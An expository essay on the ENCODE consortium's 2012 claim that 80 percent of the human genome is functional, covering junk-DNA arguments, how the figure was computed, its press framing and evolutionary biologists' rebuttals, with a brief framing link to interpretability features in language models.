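# The ENCODE dispute over genome function, and its warning for catalogues of neural-network features

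## The genome before 2012: junk DNA and the start of ENCODE

The human genome is about three billion units of DNA long, and biologists have argued for half a century over how much of it does anything for the person who carries it. *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012) assigned "biochemical functions" to 80 percent of it, based on laboratory signals such as the copying of DNA into RNA. Evolutionary biologists objected that these signals do not establish function, since a stretch of DNA can produce one and still make no difference to the organism. Researchers who study language models, the AI systems that produce text, face a similar question. They use small auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders to extract millions of internal patterns from a model. After labeling these patterns, they must ask which ones the model uses.

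A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, that has learned to predict the next piece of a text. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. A feature is a direction in those activations, meaning a particular combination of many of the numbers, that researchers suppose the network uses to represent something. A circuit is a set of internal components and connections that, according to the researchers who trace it, carries out a particular behaviour.

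### DNA, genes and selection

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, whose order carries information. A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA, a related molecule, to make a product, usually a protein. Biologists call this copying transcription. The first RNA copy, the primary transcript, covers the whole length of the gene. The cell then cuts out long interior pieces, the introns, and joins the remaining pieces, the exons, into a much shorter processed RNA. Regulatory elements are stretches of DNA that raise or lower the transcription of a gene, usually because proteins bind there. Transposable elements are sequences that can move within the genome or insert new copies of themselves into it, and they can multiply without benefiting their host.

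Mutations change some bases in every generation. If a change harms its carriers, they leave fewer descendants on average, and selection gradually removes the change from the population. A change that makes no difference spreads or disappears by chance. Sequences in which changes tend to be harmful therefore show constraint, meaning that they change more slowly between species, or vary less among living people, than DNA where changes make no difference.

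Selection also can't remove every slightly harmful mutation. Palazzo and Gregory (2014) explain in *The Case for Junk DNA* that such a mutation behaves like a neutral one if its effect on reproduction is smaller than the inverse of the effective population size. The effective size is usually far smaller than the actual population, and for humans it has historically been about 10,000, so selection can do little about a disadvantage below roughly one part in 10,000. Palazzo and Gregory place insertions of extra DNA between genes among these effectively neutral mutations. Useless sequence can therefore accumulate in a genome even though selection constantly acts on it.

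Junk DNA is DNA with no function that natural selection maintains. The term is easily confused with non-coding DNA, which is DNA that codes for no protein and makes up about 98 percent of the human genome. Some non-coding DNA is indispensable, including regulatory elements, the genes for RNAs that the cell uses directly, and the repeats that protect the ends of chromosomes. Palazzo and Gregory reject the familiar story that biologists once dismissed all non-coding DNA as junk. Researchers discussed possible functions each time they found a new type, and some early commentators found the idea of a largely functionless genome "repugnant".

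### Why many biologists expected junk

The oldest reason is that genome size does not track the complexity of the organism. In the first large survey of animal genome sizes, in 1951, Mirsky and Ris noted that a cell of the salamander *Amphiuma* holds 70 times as much DNA as a chicken's, and thought it most unlikely that the salamander had 70 times as many genes. In 1971 C.A. Thomas Jr named the puzzle the C-value paradox, after the C-value, the amount of DNA in one copy of a genome. Eddy (2012) reports in *The C-value paradox, junk DNA and ENCODE* that genome sizes vary more than 100,000-fold among eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, and that some single-celled amoebae carry up to 100 times as much DNA as a human.

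The biologist T. Ryan Gregory turned the paradox into a challenge, which Genetics Unzipped's *the onion test* dates to a blog post of April 2007. In Science 2.0's *junk dna and the onion test*, Gregory writes that the onion has about 17 picograms of DNA per genome copy, against 3.5 for a human. Gregory argues that anyone who proposes a universal function for non-coding DNA, such as gene regulation or protection against mutation, should be able to explain why an onion needs about five times more of it than a human does. The onion is not a special case. Its close relatives in the genus *Allium* range from 7 to 31.5 picograms, though they live rather similar lives.

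The onion test alone does not establish that the human genome is mostly junk, because onions might carry a lot of nonfunctional DNA and humans little. But the human genome is of average size for a mammal, and the pufferfish, also a vertebrate, has a genome about an eighth as large. Anyone who holds that nearly all human DNA is functional has to explain which of its functions the pufferfish does without.

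The composition of the genome is a second reason. Palazzo and Gregory estimate that between one-half and two-thirds of it derives from transposable elements, one of which, Alu, is present in more than a million copies. Mutation has disabled the great majority of these elements. Some have acquired regulatory roles, but there is evidence of a function for the organism in only a tiny minority. Introns make up about 40 percent of the genome, a share that overlaps with the first because many transposable elements lie inside introns. Most intron sequence accumulates mutations at about the neutral rate. The non-coding genome is therefore much less mysterious than nicknames such as "dark matter" suggest, because most of it is the decayed remains of identifiable sequences.

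Susumu Ohno, a geneticist who worked on gene duplication, made the phrase "junk DNA" popular in 1972, though others had used it in the 1960s. When a gene duplicates, one copy can keep doing the original work while the other is free to change. The spare copy occasionally becomes a useful new gene, but far more often a mutation breaks it, and the broken copy, called a pseudogene, stays in the genome. Gallagher reports in *Junk Worth Keeping* that Ohno spoke of "the remains of extinct genes" in a talk in June 1972.

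Ohno also argued that a species can keep only a limited number of genes in working order, because the more DNA it needs, the more harmful mutations each generation suffers. Gallagher puts the limit at around 100,000 genes, while the blog Sandwalk (2020) puts it at about 30,000. Even with 100,000 genes, the coding parts would fill less than a tenth of the genome if each were one or two thousand bases long.

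Palazzo and Gregory restate the argument with modern figures. A child carries between 70 and 150 new mutations. Suppose a species can bear about one new harmful mutation per generation before such mutations accumulate faster than selection removes them. If mutations are spread evenly along the genome, only about one in a hundred can be harmful, so DNA in which every base matters can make up at most about 1 percent of the genome. More recent models allow for more harmful mutations, and estimates of the number that humans actually sustain range from 2.1 to 10 per generation. Palazzo and Gregory conclude from these models and estimates that at most 10 percent of the genome has a detectable function for the organism.

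That ceiling is not strict. Many changes inside a working element do no harm, so the element can be larger than the count of harmful mutations implies. The argument also applies only to DNA whose exact sequence matters, and would not cover DNA that served purely as bulk or spacing. Palazzo and Gregory allow for this possibility but raise the onion genome again as an objection. Their figure does agree with an independent estimate from comparisons between species. These show that about 5 percent of the genome is conserved among mammals and perhaps another 4 percent is under selection in particular lineages, though Palazzo and Gregory consider the additional 4 percent questionable.

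### ENCODE and its pilot

In 2003, as the first nearly complete human genome sequence appeared, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) launched the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, or ENCODE. Dahl (2004), in *Genomics*, described its aim as cataloguing all the functional elements in the genome. Comparisons between species could show that a sequence mattered but gave little idea of why. According to the retrospective *Perspectives on ENCODE*, biologists at the time knew of specific non-coding elements at only a few well-studied places.

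The consortium began with a pilot that ran from 2003 to 2007 and covered 1 percent of the genome. Accounts of its purpose already differed. When NHGRI announced the results, it referred to a "parts list of all biologically functional elements" in that 1 percent. *ENCODE* (2007), a commentary in *Genome Research*, described a more modest aim, mainly to list elements "and not determine or validate their function".

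The ENCODE Project Consortium (2007) published the results in *Identification and analysis of functional elements in 1% of the human genome*. Thirty-five groups contributed more than 200 datasets on 44 regions totalling about 30 million bases. Half of that DNA came from well-studied regions, and the consortium picked the other half by stratified random sampling. To find transcription, the groups washed RNA over tiling arrays, which are chips carrying DNA probes that match regularly spaced points along the genome, and recorded where it stuck. To find protein binding, they used antibodies to pull out the DNA in contact with a chosen protein. They also mapped where the enzyme DNase I cuts DNA easily, because DNA open to the enzyme is often open to regulatory proteins too.

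Before giving any results, the ENCODE Project Consortium distinguished a molecule's "biochemical function", its direct behaviour, from its "biological role", the effect of that behaviour on the organism. It added that genome-wide methods nearly always measure biochemical function, which is easier to assay on a large scale.

The transcription results depended heavily on what the consortium counted. It found 93 percent of the bases inside a primary transcript on at least two independent observations. When it required two different technologies to agree, the figure fell to 74 percent. Processed RNA, the shorter product left after the cell removes introns, accounted for 14.7 percent of the bases that the arrays covered. Introns explain much of the gap, and so does an assumption behind the larger figures. When an experiment detected the two ends of a transcript, the consortium assumed that the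 cell had copied all the DNA between them.

The consortium then compared its elements with constraint, using matching sequence from 28 other vertebrates, and identified 4.9 percent of the bases as constrained. Protein-coding exons and their untranslated regions contained 40 percent of these constrained bases, and other experimental annotations overlapped another 20 percent. The experiments therefore at least partly explained 60 percent of the constrained bases. The consortium was not surprised that the rest remained unexplained, since it had tested few proteins and few cell types.

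The match was much worse in the other direction. Only 12 percent of coding exons showed no evidence of constraint, but the share was about half for most types of non-coding element and 93 percent for transcribed fragments outside known genes. The consortium also compared the overlap with a random baseline, in which a computer scattered the elements over the same regions. Most annotations overlapped constrained sequence more than chance would predict, but pseudogenes and the transcribed fragments outside known genes did not.

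The consortium called this excess of unconstrained elements perhaps the biggest surprise of the pilot. It considered two technical explanations, that its methods had missed constraint or had reported elements that were not there, and judged that neither could account for the whole excess. It then offered five biological ones:

- An assay may detect something next to the part that matters. The processed transcript around a microRNA, a tiny regulatory RNA, can lack constraint while the microRNA itself has it.
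- A region may need some general property, such as being open to proteins, that does not depend on an exact sequence.
- An element may be biochemically active and neutral, conferring neither advantage nor disadvantage.
- An element may matter in one lineage only, so that comparisons across mammals miss it.
- A binding site may vanish after another has arisen nearby to do the same job, which preserves the function in two species without preserving the same bases.

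Four of the five explanations allow for function without visible constraint, so a missing signature of selection cannot by itself show that a particular stretch of DNA is junk. The fifth is the neutral pool, which the consortium believed to be large. It described the pool as a possible "warehouse" for natural selection and recommended a more "neutral" view of many of the functions conferred by the genome. Five years before the 80 percent figure, the consortium had published the central point its critics would later make.

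### Was the transcription real?

Researchers also disagreed about how much of the genome was transcribed. van Bakel, Nislow and colleagues (2010), in *Most “Dark Matter” Transcripts Are Associated With Known Genes*, compared tiling arrays with RNA sequencing, which reads fragments of RNA directly and counts them. In human and mouse samples, 88 percent of the reads that matched a single place in the genome came from exons of known genes, and only 2.2 to 2.5 percent could not be explained by known genes or previously sequenced transcripts. They concluded that the arrays produced many false positives where transcription was low. They also extrapolated that the whole genome might appear as transcripts, though only at sequencing depths more than a hundred times greater than theirs, so the share of the genome that appears transcribed can keep rising as more sequencing is done.

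Defenders of pervasive transcription answered that van Bakel and colleagues had sampled the wrong RNA and sequenced too little of it. Their main samples were selected for RNA with a poly-A tail, which is typical of protein-coding messages. *The majority of total nuclear-encoded non-ribosomal RNA in a human cell*, a paper from later in 2010, reported that without this selection, RNA of unknown function could outweigh protein-coding RNA. In *The Reality of Pervasive Transcription*, Clark, Amaral and colleagues (2011) added that if exons, some 2 percent of the genome, take 88 percent of the reads, only 12 percent are left for everything else. They calculated that a transcript present at ten copies per cell in one brain cell out of a thousand would have had only an even chance of yielding a single read. They also argued that rare transcripts can be functional, citing a yeast RNA that functions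 at about one copy per 14 cells, but they left open the biological significance of many of the new transcripts.

In *Response to “The Reality of Pervasive Transcription”* (2011), van Bakel, Nislow and colleagues conceded that they should have written "stably transcribed". They did not dispute that most bases fall inside some primary transcript, but wrote that this was not "particularly interesting", since introns alone make up roughly half the genome and the transcription machinery starts and stops imprecisely. They also presented new data, about 131 million reads from a single cell line, sequenced without poly-A selection. About 50 percent of the reads came from introns and only about 4 percent from between genes, and isolated reads far from any gene were distributed almost exactly as expected by chance.

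Their most damaging point came from ENCODE's pilot. The consortium had checked its array signals with a second technique, RACE, which amplifies RNA outward from a known stretch of sequence. RACE detected 86 to 88 percent of the transcribed fragments in introns and between genes. It also detected transcription in 75 of 100 negative controls, which were randomly chosen regions where the arrays had found none. Either the arrays had missed a great deal of real transcription, or RACE was detecting transcription that was not there. In both cases, RACE did little to confirm the array results.

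The remaining disagreement was over the burden of proof. Clark and colleagues held that nobody should assume a rare transcript is useless before testing it. Van Bakel and colleagues held that known imperfections in transcription already explained such RNA, so anyone who claimed it had a function had to demonstrate one.

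## September 2012: how ENCODE arrived at 80 percent

While researchers argued over rare transcripts, the ENCODE consortium was extending its experiments from 1 percent of the genome to all of it. NHGRI invested about $123 million in this phase over five years, according to its press release *ENCODE data describes function of human genome* (2012). Sequencing had just become much faster and cheaper. John Stamatoyannopoulos, who led one of the groups, said in Maher's *The Human Encyclopaedia* (2012) that the consortium had produced about five times the data it promised at no extra cost. By 2012 the consortium had 1,640 datasets from 147 cell types.

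### What counted as a functional element

The ENCODE Project Consortium set out to map every functional element in the genome. In its main 2012 paper, it defined such an element "operationally" as a discrete segment of DNA that either encodes a defined product, such as a protein or a non-coding RNA, or displays "a reproducible biochemical signature". Examples of a signature are protein binding and a specific structure of the chromatin, which is DNA together with the proteins attached to it.

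Nearly all of the 80 percent depends on the signature, since the exons of protein-coding genes cover less than 3 percent of the genome. A segment qualifies if its signal reappears when a laboratory repeats the experiment, even if nobody has shown that removing the segment would affect the cell or the person. In the pilot, the consortium had separated "biochemical function" from "biological role". The 2012 abstract kept the phrase "biochemical functions", but the body of the paper defined any segment with a signature as a functional element. Clark's and van Bakel's groups had disputed who bore the burden of proof, and the paper settled that question by definition. Stamatoyannopoulos later acknowledged, in Scientific American's *Friction over Function*, that the definition has nothing to do with why a region might matter.

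### The assays

Four kinds of experiment supplied most of the signals:

- RNA sequencing (RNA-seq) shows which parts of the genome a cell copies into RNA, as in van Bakel's experiments.
- ChIP-seq uses antibodies to find protein binding, as the pilot did, and then sequences the captured DNA. The consortium mapped 119 proteins this way. Most were transcription factors, which bind DNA and regulate transcription, and 87 of the 119 recognise particular short sequences, called motifs.
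- DNase-seq uses sequencing to locate the cuts that DNase I makes in open DNA, which the pilot had also mapped. A bound protein shields the few bases it touches, which leaves a small uncut gap, or footprint, inside an open site.
- Histone marks are small chemical changes to histones, the proteins around which cells wrap their DNA. Researchers find them by ChIP-seq, with antibodies that recognise one mark at a time.

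Histone marks differ in what they indicate and how far they spread. H3K4me3 forms narrow peaks, mainly where transcription starts, while H3K36me3 extends over long transcribed stretches of genes. H3K9me3 and H3K27me3 are repressive marks. H3K9me3 is typical of permanently condensed chromatin and repetitive DNA, and H3K27me3 is typical of silenced developmental genes. Under the operational definition, a region can therefore count as a functional element because it carries a mark associated with silencing.

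The consortium gave priority to a few cell lines that grow easily in culture, including a leukaemia line, a line of blood cells that keep dividing because of a virus, and HeLa, which comes from a cervical cancer. Maher notes that such lines have unnatural properties and that HeLa's genome is full of rearrangements. Some lines had gone through most of the 24 types of experiment, but many others had gone through only one. The consortium had covered 119 of about 1,800 known transcription factors and related proteins, and 13 of more than 60 known modifications of histones or DNA.

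### From signal to coverage

To calculate the 80 percent, the consortium first used software to place the sequenced fragments from each experiment on the genome and give each base a signal value. A second program, called a peak caller, then marked regions where the signal stood out from the background. For protein binding, the consortium compared nine peak callers and kept two that gave consistent results when a laboratory repeated an experiment. Each marked region became an element with a start and an end.

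The consortium then applied a reproducibility threshold. It ran an experiment twice on separate samples and ranked the elements from each run by strength. Strong elements rank similarly in both lists, but further down the rankings diverge. A statistic called the irreproducible discovery rate estimates where this happens, and the consortium discarded the elements below that point. It used different rules for some data. For DNase sites it accepted an estimated false discovery rate of 1 percent, and for long RNA the pooled calculation included stretches with at least five reads. It also excluded 0.39 percent of the genome from most analyses because signals there were unreliable.

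Reproducibility protects against accidents of a single experiment, but it does not show whether an event matters to the cell, because a protein may bind a useless site every time. Ewan Birney, who coordinated the analysis, made this point in a question-and-answer blog post on the day of publication. *ENCODE my own thoughts* (Birney, 2012) says that some biochemical events are "biologically neutral", meaning that selection does not act on them, yet are as reproducible as any standard gene.

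In the last step, the consortium pooled the elements from all the assays and cell types, together with known exons, and counted each base once. If each set E contains the bases that one assay marked in one cell type, then

coverage = (number of bases in E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ) ÷ (number of bases in the genome).

The symbol ∪ stands for union, so a base counts if it belongs to at least one of the sets. A base that a protein touches only in the leukaemia line counts as much as one with signals in every cell type tested.

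Such a total can only rise or stay level as researchers add experiments. In the DNase data, open sites covered an average of 1.0 percent of the genome in each priority cell type and 3.9 percent in all the priority types combined. Open chromatin reached 15.2 percent when the consortium counted all its cell types and methods. About a third of the 2.9 million DNase sites appeared in only one cell type, and just 3,700 appeared in all 125, according to Maher. Much of this variety is real biology, since a liver cell and a neuron use different regulatory elements. But the total also includes every neutral event in every cell type, and any errors that pass the thresholds.

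### One dataset, many percentages

The 2012 paper gives a whole series of coverage figures besides the one that made headlines.

| A base counts if it lies in | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| any ENCODE element | 80.4% |
| sequenced RNA or a known exon | 62% |
| a region highly enriched for a histone mark | 56.1% |
| any element other than RNA and broad histone marks | 44.2% |
| a DNase site or a region bound by a transcription factor | 19.4% |
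| a transcription factor's motif at a binding site, or a DNase footprint | 8.5% |
| a protein-coding exon | 1.22% |

The rows overlap, so their percentages can't be added to get a total. RNA and histone marks alone sum to 118 percent, and since all the rows together cover 80 percent of the genome, at least 38 percent of it has both.

Removing RNA and the broad histone marks lowers coverage from 80.4 to 44.2 percent. More than a third of the genome therefore counts toward the headline figure only because a cell copied it into RNA or a broad mark covered it. Introns explain much of this. Known exons account for only 5.5 percent of the transcribed bases and DNA between genes for 31 percent, which leaves more than 60 percent for introns. The 80 percent figure was also roughly predictable. Birney points out that exons and introns already made up 60 percent of the genome in the consortium's gene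 annotation, and that several assays, including those for non-poly-A RNA and for H3K36me3, should mark all active transcription. He found an extra 20 percent beyond the expected 60 "not so surprising".

That is a good defence of the number's accuracy, but it makes the number less informative, because if a gene is active, RNA sequencing will detect its introns and the histone assay will often detect them again. Van Bakel's group had already found pervasive transcription uninteresting, partly because so much of it comes from introns.

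The 8.5 percent comes from a much stricter criterion. It includes only short sequences with evidence that a protein directly contacts particular bases, 4.6 percent from motifs and 5.7 percent from footprints, with some overlap. This is still several times the share of protein-coding exons, and Birney found it surprisingly high. It suggests that regulation may occupy more of the genome than protein-coding sequence does, which would be important even without the 80 percent. But the figure measures binding, and a protein can bind at the right sequence without changing the activity of any gene.

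To estimate how many DNase sites remained undiscovered, the consortium fitted a curve to the number of new sites that each additional cell type contributed. It predicted that the total would level off at about 4.1 million, of which it had found around half. If the strict figure of 8.5 percent is also half complete, the full figure is 17 percent, and adding 2.9 percent for all exons of protein-coding genes brings it to about 20 percent. The consortium presented this as a minimum for the share of the genome engaged in these "specific functions". The estimate assumes that the undiscovered contacts will cover about as many bases as the known ones, and that all of them count as functions.

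So the same experiments support 1, 9, 20, 44 or 80 percent, depending on which events count as functional, and none of these figures is a miscalculation. Birney later said in Scientific American's *Hidden Treasures in Junk DNA* that the data could give "a number between 9 and 80 percent".

### What the consortium found about selection

The main paper is more cautious in its discussion of natural selection than in its abstract. It cites comparisons between species in which 3 to 8 percent of bases show constraint, and notes that other analyses gave much higher estimates. The consortium then checked its elements for constraint by comparing 24 mammals and by examining genetic variation among living people.

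A transcription factor's motif occurs at many places in the genome, but the factor binds only some of them. In a well-designed test, the consortium compared bound copies of motifs with unbound copies of equal potential to bind. In every case the bound copies were more constrained among mammals and varied less among people, so binding does pick out sequences that matter more on average. But the consortium found no genome-wide evidence of selection across mammals on the newly discovered RNA sequences, although RNA was the largest class of element. Among the regions identified by protein binding or open chromatin, the share without mammalian constraint ranged from 17 to 90 percent.

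The pilot had not settled how many of its unconstrained elements were neutral and how many mattered in only one lineage. To distinguish the two, the consortium examined 104 million bases of non-repetitive DNA found only in primates, 65 percent of which lay inside ENCODE elements. New variants were rarer inside the elements than outside them, which is a sign of recent selection, and this held for both RNA and regulatory elements.

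The consortium concluded that an appreciable proportion of the unconstrained elements are necessary to the organism in particular lineages. It described the rest as "probably 'neutral' elements", which might affect cells without affecting fitness. But the rarity of new variants is an average over a whole class, so a minority of important elements could produce it even if most of the class did nothing. Birney conceded that it is hard to estimate from such data how many bases are under selection. The paper gives no estimate, and its analysis of selection does not support a figure near 80 percent.

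The consortium ran few direct tests of function. It used patterns of histone marks and open chromatin to predict 399,124 regions with features of enhancers, which are regulatory elements that can act on distant genes. It inserted a small selection of predicted enhancers into mouse and fish embryos, and more than half were active, often in the expected tissue. This supports the prediction method, but nearly all of the 399,124 regions remained untested candidates. The consortium called its work on transcription "an inherently observational study of correlation patterns".

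### The announcement

The results appeared on 5 September 2012 in 30 coordinated papers: six in *Nature*, 18 in *Genome Research* and six in *Genome Biology*. These journals linked related passages across the papers in online "threads". Further articles came out in *Science*, *Cell* and the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*. NHGRI's press package included a telephone briefing, video interviews, and Facebook and Twitter pages (NHGRI 2012).

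In its press release, NHGRI announced that researchers had linked more than 80 percent of the genome to "a specific biological function", whereas the paper's phrase was "biochemical functions". The pilot had distinguished between the two. Eric Green, the institute's director, recalled predictions that a few percent of the genome encoded proteins and the rest was junk, and added, "We now know that this conclusion was wrong." Palazzo and Gregory reject this familiar story, and finding regulatory elements in non-coding DNA did not refute the case for junk. Mike Pazin, a program director at the institute, was more careful, saying only that "this regulatory DNA" was far from junk.

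Kolata (2012) went further, reporting in the *New York Times* article *Bits of Mystery DNA, Far From ‘Junk,’ Play Crucial Role* that at least 80 percent of the DNA outside genes was "active and needed". The consortium had tested whether DNA was active, in its broad sense of the word, but not whether most of it was needed. The percentage also referred to the whole genome, not to the part outside genes. According to Scientific American's *"Junk" DNA Holds Clues to Common Diseases*, the consortium had deciphered much of the so-called junk and found it "to be not junk at all".

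This interpretation also came from ENCODE scientists. Thomas Gingeras, a senior member of the project, told the science writer Ed Yong, in *ENCODE: the rough guide to the human genome*, that "almost every nucleotide" had a function of some sort. Yong went through figures of 1.5, 8.5, 20 and 80 percent, and asked whether the 80 percent did anything important. Birney told him that 80 percent would probably rise to 100 as researchers examined more cell types, and that "this metaphor of junk isn't that useful". Under the union rule, more experiments should push the figure towards 100 whether or not the additional DNA does anything for the organism.

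Some scientists objected at once. Michael White had been testing random DNA sequences for regulatory activity. In *ENCODE Decodes the genome… but how much is functional?* (The Finch and Pea, 2012), he wrote that DNA is "generally not biochemically inert", whether or not selection has shaped it.

### Why 80 and not 20

Birney explained in the blog post that "functional" could mean that a sequence changes the biochemistry of the cell, or that it changes an observable trait of the whole organism, and that no single definition suited every conversation. ENCODE had chosen "specific biochemical activity". Birney had originally wanted to publish two figures, 80 percent overall and 20 percent as a "conservative floor", but he thought most people wouldn't have the patience for an explanation of the gap, so the consortium had to choose one. It chose 80 percent because that figure included every ENCODE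 experiment and best conveyed the difference between a genome of "dead wood" and one "alive with activity". Birney added that the larger number also helped a much wider audience see the impact of the work.

These reasons concern communication and fairness within a large collaboration, not which figure best estimates how much of the genome is useful to the organism. The contrast with dead wood also depends on activity and usefulness going together, although the same post explains why they need not. A genome could be full of reproducible biochemical events and still be mostly junk in the evolutionary sense.

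Birney's own view of function was closer to the critics' than the headline suggested. Birney called anything that selection protects in the human population "definitely functional" and favoured estimates that put 10 to 15 percent of bases in that category, while noting that others disputed the method. Birney also wanted to allow for DNA that affects a trait without affecting reproduction, with the shape of the nose as a possible example. Evolutionary evidence alone would miss such DNA. That is a reasonable argument against defining function by selection alone, but it doesn't show that such DNA makes up much of the genome.

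Later that month, Birney (2012) made a partial concession in *Response on ENCODE reaction*, writing that the consortium could have used different terminology and avoided an "unneeded, confusing discussion". In *On ENCODE's results regarding junk DNA*, Libbrecht (2012), another participant in the project, blamed both poor presentation by ENCODE and poor interpretation by the media. Libbrecht recalled that the press releases had reported "specific biochemical activity", but NHGRI's main release does not contain that phrase. Birney held to the larger conclusion, telling Scientific American that the term "junk DNA" should be "totally expunged from the lexicon".

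NHGRI also changed its language. In November it published an article on its website, *ENCODE: Deciphering Function in the Human Genome*, in which Roseanne Zhao wrote that 80 percent of the genome had "at least one biochemical activity" and that it was unknown whether all of that DNA contributed to cellular function. Zhao still called the 80 percent much higher than earlier estimates that 5 to 10 percent of the genome was functional, as if the two figures measured the same thing.

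## 2013: the evolutionary biologists' rebuttal

In 2013 evolutionary biologists objected in detail to ENCODE's claim that 80 percent of the genome is functional. In the best-known critique, *On the Immortality of Television Sets*, Graur, Zheng, Price and colleagues (2013) contrasted this figure with estimates that selection conserves less than 10 percent of the genome, and blamed the gap on faulty logic and biased statistics. They defined function as an effect that natural selection preserves, a much narrower criterion than a reproducible biochemical signal. W. Ford Doolittle, and separately Deng-Ke Niu and Li Jiang, also criticized the claim that year.

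The title refers to a television set left switched on and unattended. After a million years, rust and accidents will have ruined it, and Graur and colleagues held that any function of DNA decays in the same way unless selection protects it. The subtitle accused ENCODE of an "evolution-free gospel". The abstract ended by suggesting that the textbooks that needed rewriting were those on marketing and public relations.

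The sarcasm of Graur's paper got it noticed but also distracted from its arguments. Scientific American's *ENCODE, Apple Maps and function* recommended the paper to everyone interested in ENCODE, and compared Graur's group to a vulture at a wildebeest carcass. Popular Science's *The Drama Over Project Encode* quoted Graur calling the ENCODE scientists "computer jocks", and Science was still profiling him and his sarcasm a year later, in 2014. Sean Eddy, who had helped to plan ENCODE but criticised the 80 percent claim, complained in *The ENCODE project* (2013) that journalists had gone from one cliché, that all the textbooks were wrong, to another, an "undignified academic squabble". He wrote that one "vitriolic" critique had fuelled the squabble, which drew attention to tone at the expense of substance. Graur's paper makes several independent arguments, some stronger than others.

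### Active DNA and functional DNA

Genes that matter to the organism have recognisable properties. The cell copies them into RNA, proteins bind near the place where copying starts, and the chromatin there is open. ENCODE searched the genome for these properties. Doolittle and Brunet (2017), in *On causal roles and selected effects*, call it "simply bad logic" to infer function from them, because A implying B does not mean that B implies A. A fever does not prove that someone has influenza, even though most people with influenza have one. Graur and colleagues made the same criticism, using the error's traditional name, affirming the consequent.

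The objection matters because there are good biochemical reasons to expect DNA without a function to be active often. Palazzo and Gregory point out that the enzymes of transcription can start on random sequence. In mouse cells, freshly made RNA yields almost as many reads from between genes as from exons, yet very little of the stable RNA with poly-A tails comes from between genes. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* (Palazzo and Kejiou, 2022) adds that enzymes that supposedly cut DNA at one sequence also cut weakly at others, and that a protein part that supposedly recognises one RNA motif will bind almost any RNA when tested alone. Many imperfections of this kind harm the organism too little for selection to remove them.

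The charge does not quite apply to the consortium's definition, since a definition can't be fallacious. If "functional element" means a segment with a reproducible signature, then 80 percent of the genome lies in functional elements. The fallacy is to conclude from that result that the genome contains little junk, as Eric Green did in the press release and several ENCODE scientists did in interviews.

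Activity is evidence of function, though not proof, as the consortium's comparison of bound and unbound motifs showed. Similarly, a doctor treats a fever as evidence of influenza and estimates how many feverish patients have the disease from how common it is and how often other things cause fevers. *Genomic indicators of gene function*, a 2026 assessment, describes junk as a null hypothesis, meaning that researchers have to demonstrate function rather than assume it. It agrees with van Bakel's group on the burden of proof, more than fifteen years after the quarrel over rare transcripts.

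### What the error rates imply

Graur and colleagues complained that ENCODE had favoured sensitivity, the share of functional bases that a test flags, over specificity, the share of nonfunctional bases that it leaves unflagged. The consequences of this choice depend on how rare functional DNA is.

The following calculation is an illustration with invented error rates. Suppose that 8 percent of bases are functional, and that a test flags 95 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. Of every 1,000 bases, 80 are functional and the test flags 76 of them. It also flags 184 of the other 920. The functional share of the flagged bases is therefore

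76 ÷ (76 + 184) = 29 percent.

The test misses almost no functional bases, but 71 percent of the bases it flags are not functional. It flags 26 percent of the genome, although only 8 percent is functional. A stricter test that flagged 60 percent of functional bases and 1 percent of the others would flag 5.7 percent of the genome, and 84 percent of those bases would be functional. But it would miss 32 of the 80 functional bases.

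Pooling makes matters worse, because ENCODE counted a base if any assay in any cell type had marked it. As a second illustration, imagine 100 independent assays, each of which flags 1 percent of inert DNA, meaning DNA that does nothing for the organism. The share of inert DNA with at least one flag is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 percent.

An error rate of 1 percent would be excellent for a single assay. But the consortium had 1,640 datasets, and if these were independent, even an error rate of one in a thousand would flag about 81 percent of inert DNA at least once. The datasets were not independent, because a site that attracts a protein by accident in one cell line will often attract it in another, so the actual false positives accumulate more slowly. The similarity to ENCODE's figure of 80 percent is a coincidence.

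The consortium's reproducibility threshold does not prevent inert DNA from being counted as functional, because such DNA can produce the same signal every time. Nobody in 2012 knew how often this happens, so Eddy proposed running the assays on random sequence.

Favoring sensitivity still makes sense for some purposes. A laboratory looking for enhancers to test would rather discard some useless candidates than miss important ones. The preference becomes a bias when the same list is used to count functional elements, because every false candidate adds to the total.

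Graur and colleagues also objected that the consortium stressed statistical significance over effect size. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it, and with enough data even a tiny difference is significant. The consortium's comparison of new variants in 104 million bases of primate-only DNA, 65 percent of it inside ENCODE elements, is open to this objection. Suppose, again for illustration, that a tenth of the bases inside the elements are functional, that selection removes half of the variants from those bases, and that there is otherwise one variant per 300 bases. Variants would then be 5 percent rarer inside the elements. That difference would be about 14 times its standard error, and so highly significant, even though nine-tenths of the bases in the elements had no function.

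### Measuring constraint

The logical and statistical objections show only that 80 percent could be far too high. To argue that it is, the critics relied on evolutionary constraint. Graur and colleagues subtracted the conserved share of the genome, 10 percent, from ENCODE's 80 percent and concluded that, if ENCODE were right, at least 70 percent of the genome would be functional yet invulnerable to harmful mutation. That would require either that mutations never occur there or that they never do damage. Mutations do occur there, since this DNA differs between species at about the rate expected of useless sequence. The function would therefore have to survive almost any change to the sequence, which is not true of any known gene.

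To measure constraint, researchers align the genomes of several species, matching bases that descend from a common ancestor. They then look for sequence that has changed less than a neutral standard, which is often the remains of transposable elements that were in place before the species separated.

Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, counted insertions and deletions instead of changes to single bases. In unprotected DNA these fall nearly at random, so the distances between neighbouring ones follow a predictable curve on which long unbroken stretches are rare. Real genomes contain far more long stretches than the curve allows. The excess presumably comes from functional elements, in which selection removes insertions and deletions. An element normally has a neutral margin on each side before the next insertion or deletion, so from each long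 stretch Rands and colleagues subtracted two margins:

constrained bases = sum of (x − 2K) over the excess long stretches,

where x is the length of a stretch and K the average neutral spacing.

They ran this on 16 pairs of mammals. Humans and mice shared about 69 million constrained bases, while humans and horses, which have diverged less at the level of DNA, shared about 111 million. Simulations in which functional sequence stayed in the same place did not produce this pattern. Rands and colleagues inferred that species steadily gain and lose functional sequence, which they call turnover, and fitted an exponential curve:

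shared constrained sequence = a × e^(−bd).

Here d is the divergence between two species, b is the rate of turnover, and a is the amount of sequence that is functional in one species today, the curve's value at d = 0. The estimate of a was 253 million bases, or 8.2 percent of the genome, with a confidence interval of 7.1 to 9.2 percent. Only 2.2 percent of the genome has stayed constrained in both humans and mice. In this model, coding sequence has a half-life of more than a billion years, and constrained non-coding sequence has a half-life of about 130 million years.

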